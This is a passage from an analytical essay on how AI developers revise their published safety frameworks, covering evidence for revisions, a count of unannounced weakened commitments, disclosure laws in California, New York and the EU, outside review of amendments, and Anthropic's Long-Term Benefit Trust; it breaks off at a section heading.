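People who work under a rule may know it is bad without having any result to cite. Anthropic expected something like this in version 1.0 of its policy, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". For example, a team that has to deliver test results every three months will soon notice that it has no time to improve its methods, and no one is likely to commission a study to confirm this.

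People can find other flaws by reasoning alone. Anthropic dropped distillation attacks from its baseline security standard on the grounds that nobody gains a dangerous capability by copying a model that doesn't have one. The reasoning looks sound, but anyone could have made the same argument in 2023, so the change fails the second check.

This objection defeats a version of the test that accepts only formal studies. It is weaker if records of ordinary work also count, because a year of running tests produces evidence of schedules, missed deadlines and abandoned methods. Some of this evidence became public when Anthropic revised its policy. The discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* mentions a round of tests that ran three days past the three-month limit. The post also quotes Anthropic's admission that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as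 letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

Some of these records don't support looser rules. One participant observed that the old policy in effect set a deadline for finishing tests, although nobody knew how long they would take. Anthropic could have fixed that by setting a date for them to start. The missing techniques are a reason to require stronger tests, since weak ones understate what a model can do. An Anthropic employee replied that the models had been so far below the thresholds that better techniques probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Outsiders could argue about this only because the company had disclosed what went wrong.

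That doesn't cover flaws that someone finds by reasoning alone. The Clean Water Act has another exception, for technical mistakes in certain permits, but the regulator has to determine that there was a mistake. A developer could similarly say that it has no new evidence, identify the error in the old clause and explain why it didn't notice it at the time. Readers could then judge the argument. Such a correction could be honest even though it would fail the second check.

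### What an outsider can establish

An outsider can usually find out whether a developer has cited any evidence, but secrecy complicates this for weapons. Anthropic treats its list of worrying weapons capabilities as sensitive, and in version 2.0 it planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. A developer could handle evidence for a revised threshold the same way. The public would then know that the evidence existed and who had seen it, but not how strong it was.

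Anthropic lists when each version of its policy took effect, so a reader can check whether a study appeared between two versions, such as those of September 19, 2023 and October 15, 2024. But a study's publication date doesn't show when the company first knew the result, or whether it had already decided on the change.

To judge whether new evidence is relevant, the outsider has to know what the old clause required, which can be hard to establish. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* originally accused the company of misdescribing its own autonomy threshold, but its author withdrew the charge after another participant worked through the wording. The threshold referred to a whole class of tasks, and the five that Anthropic listed were only a sample. A reader who missed this could take a result on the five tasks as evidence about the threshold itself.

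None of these checks shows that the evidence caused the change. A company might have a sound study, published at the right time and on the right subject, and still have loosened the clause to meet a launch date.

A developer could make its explanation more credible by stating in advance what result would lead it to relax a rule. Version 2.0 already requires Anthropic to do something similar for the safeguards on dangerous models, by specifying beforehand what evidence would show that a released system is operating within the accepted range of risk. If Anthropic also stated what result would lead it to relax its thresholds, outsiders could check whether a later revision met that condition.

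## Does the developer say what changed and why?

Readers need to know which commitments a developer changed before they can weigh the evidence behind a revision. A published explanation should identify those commitments, but there are two kinds of explanation. A developer can give a justification, which explains why it changed the framework, or an enumeration, which lists each commitment it changed and whether that commitment became stronger or weaker.

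### One announcement and four changes

Suppose a developer rewrites the testing chapter of its framework and announces (the wording is invented): "A year of experience has taught us that our testing schedule left too little time for careful work. We have made our evaluation requirements more flexible." Someone who compares the two versions finds four differences:

- The company will test its models every six months instead of every three.
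- Outside experts "may" take part in the tests. In the old version, they "will."
- The company no longer promises to publish the results.
- The company has added a promise to test models that only its own staff use.

The announcement is a justification, and possibly an honest one, since time pressure is a sensible reason for a longer interval. It doesn't cover the outside experts or the unpublished results, so a reader who relied on it wouldn't know to ask about them. An enumeration would look like the list above, with "weaker" beside the first three items and "stronger" beside the last. If the company published only that list, readers would see every change but no reasons.

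Listing each change separately also makes the company's reasons easier to test. Once the change to outside testing is its own item, readers can judge whether a crowded schedule justifies it. Evidence for a revision has to bear on the clause that changed, and a company can avoid that check by giving one reason for several changes at once.

### How Zhu counts silent changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how much developers leave out of their accounts of revisions. The corpus contains 43 framework files from the twelve developers, along with the developer's changelog, redline or announcement for each revision. Comments employees made in a personal capacity don't count as the company's account.

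Nine of the files are replacements that a developer posted at the same address or under the same version label, with different text but no new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling. Zhu judged two of them material, both in a file that Meta had replaced by late March 2025.

Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, for a total of nineteen revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions and recorded 710 commitments, defined as any statement of what the developer must, will, intends to or may do. A plain description of current practice, such as "we test every model", counted as a firm promise. The coder looked for each earlier commitment's counterpart in the later version, then searched the later version for new commitments.

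A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is responsible, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence of a result. Even a small edit can be material. If a developer promises to test for dangers "including" cyberattacks and later deletes cyberattacks, the change is material because the list determined what the tests had to cover. The deletion wouldn't be material if the developer had mentioned cyberattacks only "for example". A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.

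The next question is whether someone who read the developer's account, and nothing else, would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Zhu sorts the answers into three groups:

- Announced: the reader would learn it. Meta's changelog, for instance, records that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- Partially announced: the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft reported "adjusting" how often it reviewed its framework, when it had gone from every six months to at least every twelve.
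- Silent: the developer published an account, but nothing in it would lead a reader to the change.

Two rates follow from these groups, depending on how one treats the partial announcements:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 1.0 to version 2.0 of its policy, for example, involved 79 material changes, counting additions. Anthropic announced 35 of these, partially announced 32 and did not mention 12, including the narrower pause commitment. The changelog hinted at the partially announced changes but did not fully describe them. The strict rate, which counts those changes as unannounced, is (12 + 32) ÷ 79, or 56 percent. The lenient rate, which does not, is 12 ÷ 79, or 15 percent.

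### What the count found

Four of the twelve revisions were xAI's. The company published no account of any of them, so they have no rate of silent changes. In the other eight, Zhu found that 252 of 392 material changes (64 percent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient reading. Only the strict reading counts the 134 partial announcements as silent. A reader of the accounts could properly identify the remaining 140 changes, a little over a third of the total.

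Three large revisions, two by Anthropic and one by Meta, account for 246 of the 392 changes. They don't seem to distort the result, because the unweighted average of the eight strict rates is about 66 percent.

The choice of what to count as one commitment matters more. Suppose a company reports only that it has changed its security rules. A coder will record three partial announcements if they treat those rules as three commitments, but only one if they treat them as a single commitment. Zhu therefore repeated the count by section of the framework, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. With this more generous method, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

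Leaving out xAI, by contrast, lowers the overall strict rate, which covers only companies that explain at least some of their changes. xAI's four revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting them all as silent would raise the rate from 64 to 71 percent.

As one might expect, itemized accounts of changes left out less than narrative ones, with strict silence at 61 percent compared with 70 percent. But with only eight revisions, this gap could easily be luck. Zhu checked by reassigning the labels "itemized" and "narrative" among the revisions in all 56 possible ways, and a gap at least as large appeared in 13 percent of the assignments.

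Longer accounts did not reliably cover more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words and leaves two thirds of the changes unannounced on the strict reading, while a 358-word list from Google DeepMind leaves about half unannounced. Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account. Accounts with more items tended to leave a smaller share of changes unannounced on the strict reading (rank correlation −0.58). But larger revisions need more items, and dividing the number of items by the number of changes shrinks the correlation to −0.13, so these data can't establish that itemizing helps.

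### Whether developers are quieter about weakening

About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, and developers described these changes less clearly than those that strengthened them. On the strict reading, Zhu found that 70 percent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in four (p = 0.74).

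Developers failed to mention weakenings and strengthenings at about the same rate, but they announced 37 percent of weakenings only partially, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings. They usually made clear when a change was a strengthening, but more often disclosed a weakening only as a change. If a changelog describes a rule as "adjusted" or "refined", the reader has good reason to look up the old version.

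Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, described a "structural secrecy" in which specialists each know their own part and nobody sees the whole. If that explanation holds, the staff who write a changelog would record the changes they had in mind and miss others, whether those tightened or loosened the rules. Other sociologists describe organizations that show formal rules to outsiders but act differently. Such an organization would have reason to say less about the rules it loosens.

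Zhu thinks the gap between 70 and 52 percent fits the second explanation better, but doesn't infer intent from it. The people who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new measures and keen to describe them. The lenient figures further weaken the case for intent. An organization with something to hide would presumably leave out some of its loosening altogether, but loosening changes aren't clearly more likely than others to be omitted completely.

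Another problem is that the test behind the strict comparison (p = 0.022) treats 241 changes as independent, although they come from only eight revisions. When comparing types of account, Zhu warns that such a test overstates its precision. The pattern does appear within seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven contain four or fewer strengthenings each.

### How far to trust the coding

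Zhu is the study's only author, and no other human coded the changes independently. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu then examined 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45 and correcting one. Three fresh runs of the same model differed in some way from 249 of the resulting codes, so Zhu reread those cases, had new instances of the model code them blind, and made further corrections.

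The corrections lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67 to 64 percent, but cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. This is because they moved dozens of changes from "silent" to "partially announced", and the strict rate includes both groups. The 64 percent figure is therefore much more reliable than the 30 percent one.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions.

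Most of these disagreements were over whether to code a change as "announced" or "partially announced." The strict rate and the contrast between weakenings and strengthenings both depend on that distinction. However, the models' coding would have lowered the strict rate only modestly, from Zhu's 58 percent to 52 or 55 percent.

Agreement among models of one family is weak support, since they may share blind spots and all followed a codebook that Zhu wrote. Anthropic makes these models, and its own policies account for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has released the texts, codes and instructions, so other people can repeat the coding by hand. Zhu has no comparable figure for other regulated documents, so even a perfect count would not show whether 64 percent is unusual.

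### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have begun to require developers to explain revisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB-53, took effect in January 2026. Its rules on revisions apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If such a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

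The California Legislature didn't define "material modification". Zhu's definition applies to one commitment at a time, but the statute refers to the framework as a whole. A company that weakens thirty commitments at once could plausibly call the result one modification and publish one justification for it.

The thirty-day limit also seems to let a developer loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule and publish its reasons weeks later. Stelling and colleagues were most worried about revisions made close to a decision to release a model, and in those cases a month's delay could mean the public learns of the change after the release.

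California law lets developers make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule might prohibit a company from presenting a loosening as a tightening, but it is less clear that it would prohibit a truthful justification that covers only half of the changes.

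New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same duty. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the Act's original text, gives a large developer thirty days to publish a materially modified framework and its justification for the changes. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million for any violation.

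The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. The statute doesn't specify what a justification has to contain, but that office might be able to.

The European duty comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Any update to a signatory's framework needs a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. The company must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. Neither provision requires the company to publish the changelog,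 so the regulator may learn more than the public does.

| | California, SB-53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Material modification | Material modification | Any update |
| Explanation | A justification | A justification | A changelog describing how and why |
| Deadline | 30 days, to publish | 30 days, to publish | Five business days, to give the AI Office the updated text |
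| Audience | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Express duty to list each changed commitment | No | No | No |

These duties may not cover every safety policy a developer publishes. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB-53 took effect. Anthropic designed it to satisfy the new law and left the RSP as a voluntary policy. If only the compliance document counts as Anthropic's framework under the statute, the company could loosen the RSP without having to justify the change, although it has published explanations of its RSP revisions.

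The compliance document has its own changelog, which Zhu reproduces. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic says it revised the risk tiers in all four categories to align them better with its "evolving threat models and capability assessments." This is a reason of sorts, but it doesn't show whether any tier went up or down. Readers can't check the earlier versions either, because Anthropic has removed all three from the site that hosts the document.

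### The enumeration duty

Zhu argues that lawmakers have asked for the wrong document. A company can fully justify a revision without identifying most of the changes in it. A changelog that describes "how" the framework changed may be only one line about more flexible safeguards. The announcements counted as partial had lines like this.

The rate of strict silence was slightly higher in the five revisions that developers completed after SB-53 took effect (67 percent) than in the three they completed before it (60 percent). Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases, and the law may not apply to every document in the later group.

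Zhu proposes an enumeration duty. The developer would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. In the invented example, the company would have to list the weaker promise about outside testers separately instead of putting it under "flexibility".

The work looks manageable, because even the largest revision in the corpus contained 86 material changes, and the people who drafted them already know where they are. The duty would also help anyone who audits a company against its framework, because an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every earlier unannounced change as part of the baseline.

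Europe may not need a new rule for this. Samwald and colleagues instruct signatories to read the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. A regulator could reasonably decide that a changelog that omits a weakened safeguard doesn't describe "how" the framework changed. The AI Office will also have the old and new versions, so it could compare them and ask the company about any change the changelog leaves out.

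A harder problem is that the developer would decide which changes are material and whether each one strengthens or weakens its commitments. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 and made each round more thorough, it could have called the result an improvement, but the change would count as a weakening under Zhu's rule for mixed changes. Zhu flagged 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments as mixed. Readers can at least examine a change whose label they dispute, but it is harder for them to catch one that the developer leaves off the list as immaterial.

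Developers could make the direction of a revision clearer by stating how much risk they are prepared to accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit figure lets readers see when a company weakens its standards. All twelve developers they assessed scored below 25 percent on this criterion, so such figures are unlikely to solve the problem soon.

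### What a redline adds and what it can bury

According to Zhu, a redline would satisfy the enumeration duty "mechanically" because it shows every textual difference, whether or not the company thought it important. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight labelled revisions, and Zhu gives all five a silence rate of zero by construction. Zhu checked one of them in full, the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, but Anthropic fully announced only three of them in the two written summaries it published alongside the redline.

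But a redline marks a corrected date the same way as a lowered safeguard. The redline Zhu checked had fifteen marked passages. Nine made up the five material changes, and six were editorial, such as the new version number. For two of the five changes, Anthropic published nothing to indicate whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

That revision was short enough for a reader to work through in an afternoon. If a company rewrites its whole framework, the redline will strike out most of the old text and underline most of the new, which helps readers little more than two clean copies would. A company that wanted to hide a loosened threshold could surround it with hundreds of changes to headings and punctuation. Zhu acknowledges that developers might follow the duty only in form, by marking every edit and flagging none of the material ones.

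It would therefore be better to require both a list of changes and a redline than to accept a redline alone. Readers could use the list to find the changes that matter and the redline to check that the company had left nothing off the list.

### Monitoring unannounced edits

Outsiders can also look for changes themselves. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs Watchtower, a public monitor that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits. Gallagher, who writes for the project, says it also tracks cases where a company appears to have broken its own policy. If a developer replaces a file under the same name, the old text may survive only where somebody saved a copy. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's study came from the Internet Archive.

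Watchtower supplies individual cases, but Zhu notes that it doesn't define a rate, report how reliable its judgments are, or test whether weakenings are more often unannounced. A monitor like Watchtower can establish that a company deleted a promise on a certain date and never mentioned it, but it can't establish the reason. Reporters or lawmakers can then ask for the reason, though only the company can give it.

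Gallagher also sees a limit to what publication can achieve. She complains that current laws do nothing to stop a company from weakening its commitments once they become inconvenient. A developer could fully meet the demand for a justification and an enumeration by listing every safeguard it had loosened, marking each one "weaker" and explaining candidly that a competitor was ahead. Some people would count its candor as a sign of good faith, but by its own account it would have loosened the safeguards because keeping them had become inconvenient.

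## Has anyone outside the company reviewed the revision?

A developer can publish every change to its framework, with a reason for each, and still be the only party that has judged whether the reasons are good. Under the outside-review test, an observer looks for a second judgment from people the developer doesn't control. Companies and critics use "external review" for several activities that happen at different times:

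- Amendment review: outsiders examine a proposed revision before it takes effect and give an opinion on whether the company should adopt it.
- Compliance review: outsiders check whether the company did what its framework required.
- Public criticism: people read the revision after the company has published it and object to what they find.

Amendment review is the only kind that tests the decision to revise, and it happens while the company can still change its mind. No developer appears to have published an outside opinion on a proposal to loosen its commitments before adopting it. The closest published example is Karnofsky's remark in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he received private feedback on previews of Anthropic's 2026 revision. He doesn't name the people who gave it, and their opinions remain private.

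### What compliance review and public criticism miss

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review about once a year. The reviewer will assess whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result.

A reviewer who checks only whether the company followed its own policy could confirm that the board approved an amendment and that the changelog recorded it, but would still pass a revision that removed a safeguard for no good reason. The reviewer also measures the company against whatever text is in force, so a company that loosens a rule in March and follows the looser rule until December has complied.

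Compliance review can even prompt a company to loosen its policy. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance with the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and replaced its autonomy tests without amending the policy, though the policy arguably required an amendment. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic responded to every shortfall except the missing techniques at least partly by changing the rule. Each change may have been sensible, and Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. But a company can always fix a breach by changing either its conduct or its policy, and a reviewer hired only to find breaches has no say in which it chooses.

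Critics who write after publication can at least address the revision itself. For example, readers of version 3.0 told Anthropic that two passages were unclear. One was the threshold for AI research, where "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic resolved this ambiguity and stated more clearly that it remained free to pause development even where the policy didn't require it. Anthropic said that neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance.

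These critics work without the company's confidential evidence, and they start late. GovAI's commentators on version 3.0 write that their first reaction was "rather negative" and became more positive as they studied the policy more closely. The policy was already in force by the time they had formed a considered opinion.

### Who approves an amendment

Anthropic's board still approves amendments in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, much as it did in 2023, but Anthropic now promises the public less notice of changes. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes passages from the first two versions in which the company promised to update the public text before new rules applied. In version 3.4, it promises to publish changes "prior to or on" the effective date, so the public may first see a loosened safeguard on the day it takes effect. The older wording also set no minimum notice period,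 so one day would have satisfied it.

Anthropic objects to the suggestion that it can change its policy at will. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* discusses a 2023 promise to define warning tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current one. It asks what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has "a defined process" for updates and is rigorous about them. Karnofsky makes a similar point about version 3.0. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and getting it adopted took a year of work.

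That is good evidence that the policy is hard to revise but weaker evidence that the revision is sound, because everyone who delayed or approved it was, as far as anyone has disclosed, part of Anthropic's governance.

Other developers generally describe less procedure than Anthropic does. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks found accountability provisions in all of them, but this does not show that outsiders have a role in revisions. METR defines accountability as oversight meant to encourage "adequate execution" of the policy, which is compliance, and treats updates as a separate element. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks left even decisions about individual models to company leaders or internal bodies.

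### How independent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust?

The Trust is the only body in Anthropic's amendment procedure that could claim to be independent of the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law with five trustees. They must pursue a stated purpose, which mirrors the company's own, instead of managing the trust for particular beneficiaries as ordinary trustees do.

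Anthropic says the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, in its announcement of a new trustee, *Mariano-Florentino Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of stock, held only by the Trust, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of these directors rises at certain dates and funding milestones.

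The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that the Trust should be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027, but questions how much this power matters, because a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the arrangement call this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. Stockholders may also gain from a looser safety policy, so the trustees' independence is least secure in disputes with high commercial stakes. "Powerless" is probably an overstatement, since assembling a supermajority takes effort and the trustees can act in the meantime.

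For amendments, the more immediate limit is in the safety policy itself. Version 3.4 gives the trustees different powers over different decisions:

| Decision | The Trust's role under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Amending the policy | The board consults it |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' models | Must approve, along with the board |
| Choosing outside reviewers for Risk Reports | Must approve |
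| Starting an outside review of a Risk Report | May require one |
| Annual compliance review | None stated |

If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models are already dangerous, it needs the trustees' approval. But it only has to consult them before deleting the rule that requires this approval. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, though that would be a drastic way to object to one rule change.

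The policy also doesn't require anyone to publish the trustees' advice. When the board loosens a commitment, outsiders can't tell whether all five trustees supported the change or the board went ahead despite their opposition. Anthropic could easily fix this by publishing a short statement from the trustees with each revision. This wouldn't fully replace an outside opinion, because the trustees are part of the company's governance.

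### What an amendment review would need

Anthropic has already written detailed terms for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, and most of them would also suit reviews of amendments. Suppose the developer in the earlier example wants to raise its weapons threshold from 10 percent to 30 percent because of a laboratory trial that is too sensitive to publish in full. A reviewer who signed a confidentiality agreement could read the full trial, the draft amendment, and the tests on the company's next model. Outside review is therefore especially valuable to an honest developer with secret evidence, because that developer would fail a test based on publication alone.

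The reviewer would need to see more than the evidence the company chose to cite. For example, a model awaiting release might score 20 percent on the tests, which would have exceeded the old threshold but not the new one. That wouldn't prove bad faith, but an opinion written without knowing it would be of little use.

Anthropic's terms also bar the reviewing organization from holding a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers, and everyone above them in their organization, may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also says that reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. An auditor that relies on repeat business from AI developers has a reason to review them favorably, even if it owns no stock in them.

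The reviewer's opinion has to be public, because otherwise outsiders must rely on the company's account of it. Under Anthropic's terms, reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they want, including complaints about how the company treated them. If a company proposes to weaken its commitments, the opinion should assess each weakened commitment separately, because a reviewer could accept a new weapons threshold but reject a security change in the same draft.

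The company then needs time to answer before its board votes. Anthropic asks reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. A similar period for the 2026 revision, with perhaps two weeks for a reply, would have added about six weeks to a process that took a year. Karnofsky wants future revisions to involve somewhat less friction than that one did, and a developer stuck with a harmful rule would have good reason to object to the delay. But he also wants people to scrutinize revisions by asking whether the changes are "good on the merits", and a reviewer who reports before the vote is in the best position to do that.

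A standard method would make such opinions easier to compare. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading a framework from A to F on seven criteria, including external scrutiny. A reviewer could grade the current and proposed texts this way and publish both sets of grades side by side. A lower grade for the proposed text wouldn't settle whether the change was justified, but the company would have to explain the drop.

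### Audit laws and embedded evaluators

Lawmakers and companies have recently turned to outside scrutiny, though mostly in forms that resemble compliance review. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Such an audit tests a revision only if the auditor has to compare the old and new frameworks and judge the reasons for the changes. An auditor who only has to check whether the company followed its framework will measure it against the loosened text. The same distinction applies to California's auditor law. Qualified and independent auditors are useful for reviewing amendments, but someone still has to assign them that task. Even an auditor with a broad remit would usually start after the revision had taken effect, unless the law also delayed the revision until the audit was finished.

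In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could learn things that a later audit would miss, such as whether managers began to complain about a threshold only after a model had crossed it. That would help establish why the company acted, which is the hardest part of judging good faith. But access to models and staff doesn't by itself include a right to see draft amendments, or to publish an opinion on them before the board votes. Without both rights, an embedded evaluator might be unable to warn anyone before the company weakens a commitment.

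### Are there enough qualified reviewers?

Companies can fairly object that there is hardly anyone to do this work. Anthropic says that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for outside review of its Risk Reports, and calls its own efforts an experiment. Karnofsky explains that independence is hard to find because many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community, which reviewers would probably come from. Those employees could also become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing, so even an organization with no current stake in the company might hope for money from Anthropic's staff. Government agencies have fewer such ties, but he thinks they are unlikely to want to comment publicly on particular companies.

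METR has the expertise to review a revision and describes itself as independent, but it worked with Karnofsky on the original idea of these policies, so it might find it awkward to judge how far a company has departed from them. The AI safety field is also small, as an exchange in the LessWrong discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* shows. In an argument about whether METR had drawn talent away from other projects, a member of METR said that only around two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant disagreed, having recognized about half of METR's staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years.

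Karnofsky also worries about the power a reviewer would have. People will tend to believe a reviewer whom the company chose and who has seen its secrets. If the reviewer is unreasonable, the company can't easily defend itself in public without revealing the details in dispute. This is a real drawback, and a good reason to let the company publish its reply alongside the opinion, or to give a second reviewer the same access when the two sides disagree about something confidential.

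The shortage matters less for amendments than for full assessments of a model's dangers, because a reviewer of an amendment has to examine only the commitments that changed and the evidence for changing them. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and several of those revisions were minor. Anthropic already allows different experts to review different parts of a Risk Report, and a developer could split up an amendment in the same way, with a security specialist reviewing one clause and a biologist another. A lawyer or an auditor with no background in AI safety could do some of the work, such as checking whether the stated reasons cover every weakened clause.

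GovAI adds that a company that finds too few reviewers can help create more by committing to work with them, which would show demand for their services. Karnofsky makes a similar argument about Risk Reports. Anthropic has promised outside review of these only at a very high level of capability, but it hopes the promise will encourage reviewers to prepare. Anthropic has made no such promise for amendments, so potential reviewers have little reason to prepare to review them.

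## Does the developer tighten as readily as it loosens?

Even a careful outside reviewer may find a single revision reasonable, so it helps to look at the whole series. Early frameworks are probably too strict in some places and too lax in others. Some laboratory trials will show that a model helps novices less than the company feared, and others that it helps them more. A developer that follows the evidence might raise its weapons threshold from 10 percent to 30 percent after the first kind of trial, but it would lower the threshold to perhaps 5 percent after the second. If a company only ever loosens its commitments, either the evidence has been unusually one-sided or the company is not acting on the findings that call for tightening.

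Outsiders can begin this test with nothing but the published texts.

### How many changes loosen a commitment

Zhu also recorded whether each change tightened or loosened a commitment. In the twelve traced revisions, developers changed 306 existing commitments in substance, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 of those, or 75 percent. Relocated commitments survive only in another document or a non-binding section, but there were just eight, and excluding them barely changes the percentage. In nine of the twelve revisions, most of the changes were loosenings. The exceptions were the 2026 revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta, and an xAI revision with only four such changes.

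No single company accounts for the result. The share of weakenings stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one developer is left out. Zhu counts mixed changes as weakenings, which raises the share slightly. It is 70 percent when mixed changes are excluded.

Counting new commitments makes a much bigger difference. The 75 percent covers only commitments that were already in the earlier version, but developers also added 173. If each addition counts as tightening, loosened commitments account for 230 of 479 changes, slightly under half, and are the majority in only six revisions. (Zhu's tables differ by one change in a Google DeepMind revision, which doesn't affect these percentages.) A single Meta revision supplied 57 of the additions, and without Meta the share of loosening rises to 55 percent.

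| What the count includes | Loosened | All changes | Share loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing commitments | 230 | 306 | 75% |
| Existing commitments, without mixed changes | 177 | 252 | 70% |
| Existing and new commitments | 230 | 479 | 48% |
| Existing and new commitments, without Meta | 219 | 398 | 55% |

Each way of counting has merit. A developer that discovers a new danger will probably add a commitment, and a count that ignores additions would miss that. But Zhu counts even a "may" as a commitment, so a new sentence about experts the company may consult counts as much as a firm duty. Additions also don't show whether the company strengthens an existing safeguard once evidence shows that it is too weak. The 75 percent figure is better for that narrower question.

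### Why a count can't settle the matter

All of these counts give every commitment the same weight. Suppose a developer adds three reporting requirements and drops a promise like the pause commitment that GovAI traces through the early versions of Anthropic's policy. Under Zhu's method, this would count as one loosening and three additions, so the revision would look like a tightening. But a pause keeps the company from building a model it can't secure, while a report may only tell people that the company has built one.

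One could weight each commitment by its cost to the company. Six months without a new model costs far more than a few reports, so the dropped pause would outweigh the reports. Someone who never believed the company would pause might argue instead that a candid report protects people better because it could prompt a government to act. Any set of weights depends on a judgment about which commitments reduce risk, and people who argue over a revision usually disagree about that judgment.

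A revision that mostly loosens commitments also has an innocent explanation. Companies wrote their first frameworks when they knew little, and they may have promised too much. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", although the policy had always allowed for revision. If a developer adopts ten strict rules because it doesn't yet know which ones it needs, and later learns that it needs only three, an honest revision would loosen seven rules and tighten none.

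If this were the whole explanation, we would expect later revisions to loosen less, since the first would already have corrected much of the excess. Zhu's figures allow a rough check. At Google DeepMind, loosening made up 74 percent of changes to existing commitments in the 2025 revision and 38 percent in 2026. At Anthropic, the share rose from 82 percent in version 2.0 of its policy to 93 percent in version 3.0. The increase at Anthropic is evidence against the innocent explanation but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic may have left its largest mistake in place in 2024.

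The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that walking back a promise hurts a company even if the promise was a mistake and the reason for dropping it is strong, because people relied on it and will find the next one harder to trust. This complaint is fair but separate from bad faith, since a company can break its word for honest reasons.

### The AI Safety Index

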